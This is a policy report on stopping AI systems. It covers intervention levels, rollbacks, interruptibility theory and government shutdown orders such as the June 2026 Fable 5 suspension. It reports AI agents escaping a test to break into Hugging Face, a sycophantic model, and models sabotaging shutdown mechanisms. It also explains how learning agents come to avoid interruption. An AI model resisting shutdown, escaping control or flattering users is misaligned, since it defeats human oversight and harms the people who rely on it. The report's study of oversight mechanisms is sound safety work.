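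Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it was able to scan them afterwards with Claude Sonnet 5. Staff then read 62 flagged conversations that were not part of Anthropic's own safety tests and found none that gave an attacker usable help, though the scan may have missed some cases. If Anthropic had deleted all conversations after 30 days, it could have checked less than a tenth of the period.

Thirty days would also have been too short for OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI's agents left their first message 68 days before the alert on July 19, and the company had to go back through old training runs to find out how the behaviour had developed. Those were OpenAI's own research records, which raise fewer privacy concerns than customers' conversations. Keeping customers' data for longer would make investigations easier, but it would also expose more confidential material if someone broke in.

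Anthropic has since offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. It combines automated safety monitoring with the option of storing data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. The inline classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic cannot search later for patterns the classifiers missed.

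## Stopping a running system in part or in whole

When an alarm proves real, someone has to choose how much to stop. A kill switch is any mechanism for rapidly halting an AI system or part of it, so the term covers both blocking one payment and switching off a data centre. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out the options by the level at which someone intervenes, the organisation with technical control at that level, and the actions that organisation can take. The organisation with control may not be the one that built the model.

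### Eight levels of intervention

The scheme gives roughly eight levels for a hosted model. The times below are rough estimates for a well-prepared organisation. They start when somebody gives the order and exclude the time needed to decide.

| Level | Who can act | Time to take effect | What else stops | How to verify the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Developer, or the customer for a tool call | Seconds or less | Nothing | The log shows no further output and no tool call |
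| One session | Developer or customer | Seconds | Any honest work in that session | No more requests arrive from it, though a new session may open |
| An agent's credentials | The companies whose systems the agent uses | Seconds to hours, since some credentials work until they expire | Other software using the same credentials | A test login fails |
| An account | Developer or cloud company | Minutes | All the customer's work | The server refuses every request from the account |
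| A model version | Developer, on every route that serves it | Minutes to a day | Everyone using that version | Test requests fail on every route |
| A network connection | Whoever runs the network | Seconds to minutes | Everything sharing the connection | Traffic stops, unless the agent has another route |
| A chip | Data centre or cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Every request the chip was handling | The chip is off, but its work may have moved |
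| A data centre | Its operator or the power company | Minutes or longer | Every customer in the building | Easy on site, but copies may run elsewhere |

The list is only roughly ordered from mild to severe because, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, each level has narrow and broad versions. For example, a network operator can block a single address or cut off many at once. Disconnecting one chip would interrupt fewer people than suspending a large customer's account, but it would rarely help, because serving software can usually send the work to another chip.

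Some commercial products already cover the upper part of the table. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

The credentials matter because an agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains why stopping either one leaves something running. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another way to do the task. Stopping the retailer's refund agent therefore takes at least two actions: blocking further responses from the model and blocking the agent's access to the bank.

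The division also gives the operator a dependable place to intervene. If the operator revokes the program's password, the program loses the access that password gave it, even if the model writes "I refuse to stop." TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends keeping the switch outside the model's reasoning loop, where the agent can't override it.

A switch should also check the identity and authority of whoever sends a stop order, without relying on the agent, because anyone who can fake an order can take a service offline. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

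### Choosing the least disruptive stop

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, a person giving an order may first need to work out where the incident is coming from and which action, or combination of actions, would end it with the least disruption. That person also needs to know who controls the action, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody is sure that the mildest action will work. Suppose a narrow stop costs n and works with probability q, while a broad stop costs B and always works. If the narrow stop fails, it allows further harm h before anyone notices. Trying the narrow stop first is better when

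n + (1 − q) × (h + B) < B

Suppose a narrow stop costs $100 and works 90 percent of the time, while a broad stop costs $20,000. If a failed narrow stop would allow another $5,000 of harm, trying it first and using the broad stop only if it fails costs $2,600 on average, which is better than starting with the broad stop. If failure would allow another $1 million of harm, the average cost rises to $102,100, and the operator should go straight to the broad stop. Quickly verifying whether the narrow stop worked reduces the harm a failure allows, so the operator can use narrow stops more often.

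A misused account is usually the easier case. Suppose a thief steals one API key (the password a program uses to reach the model) from a software company with 300 employees and uses it to write ransomware. Blocking the request or ending the session achieves little, because the thief can start again. Blocking the thief's network address may not work, because addresses are easy to change. Cancelling the key ends the misuse and interrupts only the company software that uses the same key. If the thief also has an administrator's login and can create new keys, the model's developer has to suspend the account, and all 300 employees lose access. The developer can check its own logs to confirm that either measure worked, though it should also look for the same activity under other accounts.

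An agent is much harder to stop when nobody knows where it is running. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require a combination of broader stops and more coordination.

The developer still has some control if the agent's program depends on a hosted model. It can search its logs for requests that match the attack and suspend the account behind them. If it can't find the account in time, it may have to take the model version offline for everyone. Doing that would be absurd over a few bad refunds but might be reasonable to stop an attack on a hospital. If the agent is running on a copy of the weights somewhere else, the developer can't stop it by suspending accounts or taking its hosted model offline.

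An organisation under attack can stop the intrusion itself without waiting for the developer. Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from. This kind of stop protects only that organisation, since the agent can still try other targets.

It is also hard to confirm that an agent in an unknown location has stopped, because it may still be running without visible activity. OpenAI overlooked one version when it shut down its research models in July, even though they were on its own computers.

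Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that existing security tools could isolate a system as long as defenders know where it is running, but he called doing so worldwide "almost an impossible thing to do". The Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008, posed a similar problem. According to Perez, containing it required voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because people would have quit.

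### What makes a stop orderly

Even a stop at the right level can do damage if it interrupts an operation partway through. Chemical plants are an extreme case, because cutting the power may cause the explosion the operators fear. Perez describes a machinery standard that distinguishes cutting the power immediately from a controlled stop, in which the machine slows down safely before the power goes off.

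The retailer's agent needs both controlled and immediate stops. Suppose the alarm sounds when the agent is halfway through exchanging a customer's table. A controlled stop would refuse new tasks and give the agent 30 seconds to finish or reverse the exchange. But if the agent is also paying a fraudulent $40 refund every two seconds, it would pay 15 more in that time, a loss of $600. The retailer could avoid most of this loss by cutting off the refund tool at once and letting the order tool run for the 30 seconds. If the retailer has reason to think the agent is hostile, it should cut off everything and have a person repair the order.

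Stopping the agent does not cancel what it has already set in motion. It may have scheduled emails for the evening or queued payments at the bank. Someone has to find and cancel these, which is much easier if the agent's program has kept a list of unfinished actions outside the agent's control. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that it does not define this state. For the retailer, a reasonable definition would be that no order is half changed and no payment is waiting without a person's approval.

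Withdrawing an agent's credentials has to cover any sub-agents it has created. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. It also suggests narrowing the agent's authority where a full stop would cause serious losses. For example, the retailer's agent might lose its power to pay refunds but keep answering questions about deliveries. Whoever cleans up afterwards will need separate credentials, because the agent's credentials will no longer work.

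The operator should also save the records before turning off the machines, since an abrupt loss of power can corrupt the logs that would show what happened.

All of this depends on preparation. Carlucci and colleagues require that a deployment never create a dependency that prevents a rollback or an emergency shutdown. If the retailer lets its agent run the only system that can process returns, it may be unwilling to turn the agent off because returns would stop. Carlucci and colleagues also require backup ways to stop the system, such as isolating it from the network, and a redesign to remove the dependency before the system returns to service.

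### Returning to an earlier version

Blocking accounts won't fix a fault in the model itself, but the developer can replace the new version with an older one, which is called a rollback. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, after an update made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

| April 2025 | What happened |
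|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | It completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | It monitored early use, and by Sunday the problem was clear |
| Late Sunday 27 | It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model, to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 | It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users had the old version back, and paying users were due to get it later that day |

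OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives the order in which users got the old version back. The episode lasted about five days, and the rollback took only one of them.

OpenAI used a mild measure, a new system prompt, while it prepared a stronger one, a rollback to the old version. The new prompt didn't require changing the weights, so OpenAI could reduce much of the harm on Sunday night. The rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Its servers presumably had to load the old version and take over traffic gradually. A day's delay was tolerable for flattery, though OpenAI acknowledged possible risks to users' mental health. If the new version had been helping people make weapons, OpenAI could have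 taken it offline first and restored the old one afterwards.

A rollback removes improvements along with the fault. The update was also supposed to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI thinks that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the sycophancy together. Because it had combined them in one model, it could not simply remove the harmful part. A rollback also works only if the older version doesn't have the same fault.

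### Deciding when to restart

The faulty update had passed OpenAI's tests. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, so if OpenAI had used the same tests to decide whether to bring the update back, it would presumably have passed again. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the numbers look good.

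The retailer should likewise test its repaired agent on the order note that fooled it and on variations of that note. It could then restart the agent with a refund limit of $20 and raise the limit as the agent proves reliable.

Having an agent continue from where its old session stopped is risky. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six models by adding to, revising or withdrawing part of a task while the agent was working on it. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. The study did not test emergency stops, but an agent resuming work after someone has reversed its refunds faces much the same difficulty. A new session with an accurate summary of the current state is probably safer. The agent should also get new credentials, as it does when someone restarts a sandbox (an isolated environment) in NVIDIA's OpenShell software.

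Somebody also needs the authority to approve the restart. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that specifies who may return a stopped system to service, or on what evidence. The people losing money from a stop have a reason to end it early, while a security team that loses nothing may be too slow. The retailer could require its security lead to confirm that the cause is gone, and set a deadline for the lead to either approve the restart or explain the delay to the chief executive.

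### Whether interruptions teach a system to avoid them

A system that learns from experience might also learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. In a simplified calculation, working outside then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody wanted. In other circumstances, a robot could learn in the same way to disable its stop button.

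Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, meaning the rule by which an agent chooses its actions:

policy followed = θ × I × interruption policy + (1 − θ × I) × agent's own policy

Here I, between 0 and 1, expresses whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ limits the probability that the interruption takes hold. The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and any interruption policy, θ can rise towards 1 in such a way that

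value of the best possible policy − value of the agent's own policy → 0

as time passes. Both values assume that nobody interrupts the agent again, and both start from the situation it has actually reached. In other words, past interruptions leave no lasting bias in what the agent would do if left alone.

Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods, and both add the immediate reward to a discounted estimate of what comes next:

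Q-learning: r + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: r + γ × value of the next action actually taken

where r is the reward and γ is the discount. Suppose the robot's best next action is worth 1, but on half its trips an operator forces it to take an action worth 0. Q-learning uses 1 every time, so the interruptions don't matter. Sarsa averages 0.5 and learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also showed how to repair Sarsa, by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the calculation instead of the one the operator forced.

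*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea with an agent that had to cross a tile where it faced a 50 percent chance of being stopped. The agent could take a longer path to press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the policy it actually follows, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, did not, though the researchers had to make sure it learned from the forced action rather than the one it had chosen. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that one way of extending Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, which complicates the division between the two kinds of method.

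We can conclude little about today's language models from the 2016 proofs. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the proofs assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A language model rarely sees the same long conversation twice, and an agent that has deleted a customer's only copy of a file can't return to the earlier situation. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and θ has to stay below 1 while the agent learns. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its constant at the maximum, an interruption would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant would reduce the failures but not eliminate them. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language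 models, can be made safe.

Even a safely interruptible agent may not do what an operator wants. The proofs assume the reward is correct, so an agent with a faulty reward would return to the same bad behaviour after every interruption. A safely interruptible agent would also have no reason to save its work before a planned shutdown, because it acts as if the shutdown won't happen. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

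A deployed language model's weights usually don't change during use, so stopping a customer's session doesn't immediately teach it anything. Interruptions could bias the model later if the developer trains it on records of interrupted sessions. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* argues that leaving those records out can cause a different bias. If operators stop a risky action whenever it starts to go wrong, the remaining records show only its successes, and the model may learn to take the risk more often.

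Models can also resist being stopped even when earlier interruptions haven't taught them to. Perez cites experiments in which some models from 2025 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97 percent of runs, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and among 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, Perez found only two in which a system resisted being stopped, though it is unknown what share of incidents is reported. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests compliance more realistically by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of ordinary work. Until such tests show that models reliably comply, an operator has good reason to use stops that work without the model's cooperation.

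## Government orders to suspend or shut down a model

A government usually doesn't control the servers that run a hosted model, so it has to order the developer or a cloud company to stop the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that barred only foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

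### The 18 days

| June 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 | Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time and switched both models off |
| 16 | Bloomberg published the order |
| 23 | A customer sued to overturn it |
| 26 | Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 | Commerce lifted the controls, and both models were back the next day |

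Fable 5 had been available for three days when the government's order came, and it was then unavailable for 18 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off within hours. Almost all of the 18 days were therefore spent deciding whether and how to bring them back.

How long Anthropic had to comply is less certain. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts it at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such deadline, and a later account from the company says only that the order took effect immediately. These accounts could both be true if the order was binding at once and officials also gave a time by which they expected access to be cut. Either way, Anthropic had no time to build anything new.

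Anthropic announced on June 12 that it was removing both models "for all users", and nothing in its two accounts suggests that some early users kept access. But the order didn't affect its other models, so the small group that had received an earlier version of Mythos presumably kept that version.

Commerce first relaxed the order for organisations. On June 26, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption restored access for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

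Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. Other developers therefore learned little about how to avoid a similar order or get one lifted.

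### Why an order about some users stopped all of them

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality while they were using the models. A hosted service typically has a record of a user's account, payment method and network address. The address gives a rough location, but this could not identify foreign nationals inside the United States, whom the order also covered.

Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A developer that wanted to exclude only these people would have to see a passport, a residence card or similar proof from every user. An ordinary driving licence usually proves neither status. The developer would also need some assurance that the person typing was the one who had shown the document, since people share and steal logins.

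Business customers are harder to check because the developer may see only an API key. It would have to rely on each customer to check its own staff and contractors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that companies might have to control every system that passes text to the model, including internal tools and autonomous agents. If the furniture retailer's customer-service agent ran on Fable 5, a Mexican shopper asking about a sofa would be sending prompts to a restricted model. It is unclear whether that would count as access, and few shops could check a shopper's nationality before answering.

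Even a very good nationality check would have left some violations. Suppose a service has 200 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and its check catches 99.9 percent of the foreign nationals while wrongly rejecting 1 percent of the Americans. It would let through 100,000 foreign nationals and lock out a million Americans. Some missed cases are acceptable in a commercial safeguard, but an order to suspend all access by any foreign national allows none.

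Commerce could have based a narrower order on information developers already have. It could have barred users in particular countries. Developers can estimate a user's country from billing details and network addresses, although some people would hide their location. It could have listed approved organisations, as it did two weeks later. Or it could have told Anthropic to block the technique that worried it, as Anthropic's new classifier eventually did.

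The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from working on it. The June 26 exemption let the employees work with Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5, the model with the reported weakness.

### What evidence each side gave

The government made its case mostly through David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

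Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company called the order a misunderstanding. It did not address the claim that it had refused an earlier request, but Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

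Both sides could be describing the same test result, but they disagree about how much harm a suspension would prevent. Under the earlier rule for interruptions, a stop that would prevent more harm is justified at a lower probability of harm. Suppose 18 days without Fable 5 cost its users $180 million, and misuse would cause $10 billion of damage. If attackers could do this damage only with Fable 5, the suspension would be justified at any probability above 1.8 percent. If they could do 99 percent of it with other models, the suspension would prevent only $100 million of damage, and the probability would have to be above 64 percent.

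Anthropic's claim is the easier one to test because it names the other models, although an outsider would also need Amazon's report. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer, but its claim got some support from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap, so this doesn't fully settle the matter.

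Nobody had an agreed way to say how serious the gap was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak, meaning a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, on four points:

- how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
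- how easily someone could find or learn the technique.

If Anthropic described the June technique correctly, it would score very low on the first point but perhaps high on the last two, since asking a model to fix some code takes neither effort nor special knowledge. Adding up the four scores could make the technique look fairly serious even though it gave attackers nothing new. If such scores were used to justify shutdowns, a very low score on the first point would need to rule one out regardless of the total, and someone other than the developers would need to do the scoring.

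### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce sent its order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule would require. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The department gave two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada.

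The larger legal problem is that a foreigner's use of a model on an American server may not be an export. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but a user of Fable 5 never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer sent over the internet as a release of the model. Under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not enough on its own to count as a release either. The Commerce Department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

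Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign developer could use distillation to copy the model from its answers. However, engineers can also reverse-engineer compiled software with effort, and the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude it. The second, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some individual answers, such as working attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. This is more plausible, but the letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer.

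Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the court may never rule on these questions. The administration can also informally ask a company to limit a model's release, which needs no legal basis and which nobody can appeal. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved customers because the government had asked it to.

### Four legal designs

Legislators in the United States and Europe have tried to more carefully define the power to stop a model. The table compares the June letter with a bill, a set of recommendations and a law.

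| | Commerce's letter | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | California's recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A national security risk | A serious incident that has already occurred | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | European Commission |
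| Proof required | The department's own judgement | The secretary "determines" that the incident occurred | For the legislature to settle | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Speed | Immediate | As soon as practicable | Immediate | No fixed deadline |
| Scope | All foreign nationals | Anything from one account to a full shutdown | The dangerous model | The EU market |
| Appeal | A lawsuit | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | For the legislature to settle | The EU courts |
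| Restoration | When Commerce agrees | No procedure | For the legislature to settle | No procedure |
| Status in early December 2026 | Withdrawn on June 30 | Not passed | Not yet law | In force since August 2 |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. It was still in committee in early September, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January.

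The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which is close in approach and wording to the 2023 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues.

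The secretary of homeland security could give an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An incident qualifies if the system

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
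- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second of these requires actual damage, so the secretary could act on early signs of trouble. But the list covers systems that misbehave, and the worry in June was that people would misuse a system that did as they asked, so the secretary probably could not have used this power against Fable 5. Lieu nevertheless cited the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restrictions in support of the bill (Office of Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Commerce would keep its export powers, so the bill would not prevent another letter like the one in June.

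It is also unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face incident. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. But it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

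The bill specifies more carefully than the June letter how a stop takes place. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the weights and records, tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other means, and report to Congress. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, 18 days of defiance would lead to $360 million in penalties, which the largest companies covered by the bill could afford but which would severely harm the smallest.

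An appeal would be slow compared with the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The model could be off for a week before the company had a reply from the same official who gave the order. The company could then turn to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The bill gives customers no part in this process, so a firm in Legion's position would have to find another way to sue.

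The bill does not say how an order ends. Perez found the same gap in other laws and policies. The secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but a company that had fixed the fault would have no right to a decision on whether the fix was good enough, unless it appealed the original order. That appeal might fail if the order was justified when the secretary gave it, even if the danger had since passed.

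### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18 told two state agencies to recommend new laws by November 16, including a way to require kill switches. The order itself gave nobody the power to stop a model, although it is sometimes described as a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill containing some of the same measures, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

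Under recommendations released on November 18, developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

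If the state acts only after a refusal, the first decision stays with the developer, which knows its system best and can stop it fastest. However, a refusal doesn't show who is right. If Sacks's account is correct, Anthropic refused in June because it thought the danger was trivial, and a state official would have faced the same disputed evidence as Commerce.

California would get the evidence from independent auditors. The state would license them and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It might also assign auditors to companies, because auditors have a reason to please the developers who hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

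None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission already has the kind of power that the American proposals would create. Since August 2, it has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its AI Office does not publish such actions, so it is unknown whether the Commission has used this power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

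Article 93 of the AI Act also allows milder steps. The Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk, and the AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and leave the model on the market. This procedure is sensible for a weakness that takes weeks to fix, but much less suited to an agent attacking a hospital, because the developer would have to act long before the dialogue ended.

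An order limited to the EU market is also easier to carry out than one based on nationality, because a developer can use billing addresses and network locations to decide whom to cut off. The Commission would have less power over a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI says the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market, and it is unsettled whether the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to that model.

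The AI Act's separate rule about halting "in a safe state" covers only high-risk systems, meaning those used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit decisions and running critical infrastructure, or built into certain regulated products. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. This is a design requirement and doesn't give officials the power to press the button. Coverage depends on what the system is used for, so the retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside the rule, while a system that screens its job applicants would probably be covered, even if both used the same model. The rule was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators moved to postpone it to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

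### Who should be able to order a stop

One argument for letting governments order a shutdown is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer loses money and customers when it stops a model, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI's tests continued. A government can consider the harm to others when deciding whether to order a stop, and a developer that knows it could receive such an order has more reason to act early.

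Not all developers oppose the idea. Shortly before the June letter, Amodei wrote that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the suspension, Anthropic still supported a power to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but complained that Commerce had followed no such process.

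The law can also require a company to be able to stop a model without giving the government the power to decide when. This requirement is easier to defend because the developer needs that ability for its own emergencies. Mark Beall made the point by saying, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He is president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act.

Critics worry more about the power to give the order. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the official, and it partly answers the other two questions by listing the incidents and requiring a proportionate response. But an unintended goal could be almost anything, from an agent that copies its own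 weights to one that deletes the wrong folder while rushing to finish a task. A secretary who read the bill broadly could find a covered incident at most large developers in most weeks.

The history between Anthropic and the Trump administration makes this more than a theoretical worry. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised Commerce for applying export controls to a disfavoured company without published criteria. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, they should also apply to many models from other companies.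 Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to extend them, even to models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but outsiders have no good way to rule that out.

A low standard of proof would also affect every frontier developer. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new frontier model, because every known safeguard has some weakness of this kind. This is a sound objection to that standard, but not to one based on how much the weakness adds to what attackers can already do.

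The UK government raised a different objection when it rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Hale (2026) reported the decision in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, whose headline refers to systems made in the United States. If the worry is an American system that nobody can control, a British switch would do very little. The objection is weaker against a power to remove a faulty service from the British market, which is roughly the power the European Commission has over the EU market. It hardly applies in California, where some of the largest AI companies are based.

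Making emergency orders temporary could meet some of the other objections. A government could order a stop on weak evidence, but the order would lapse after, say, seven days unless an independent body had examined the evidence and renewed it. The June order would then have ended on June 19 unless Commerce had persuaded someone outside the department that the weakness was dangerous. A week's suspension would still have hurt Anthropic's customers, but much less than 18 days did, and Commerce would have had to put its evidence in writing. An order could lapse while a real problem remained, so the reviewing body would need technical staff who could reach a decision within the week.

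## Models that run outside the developer's reach

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours in June because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. But developers also supply models to customers who run them on closed networks, and some publish the weights for anyone to download.

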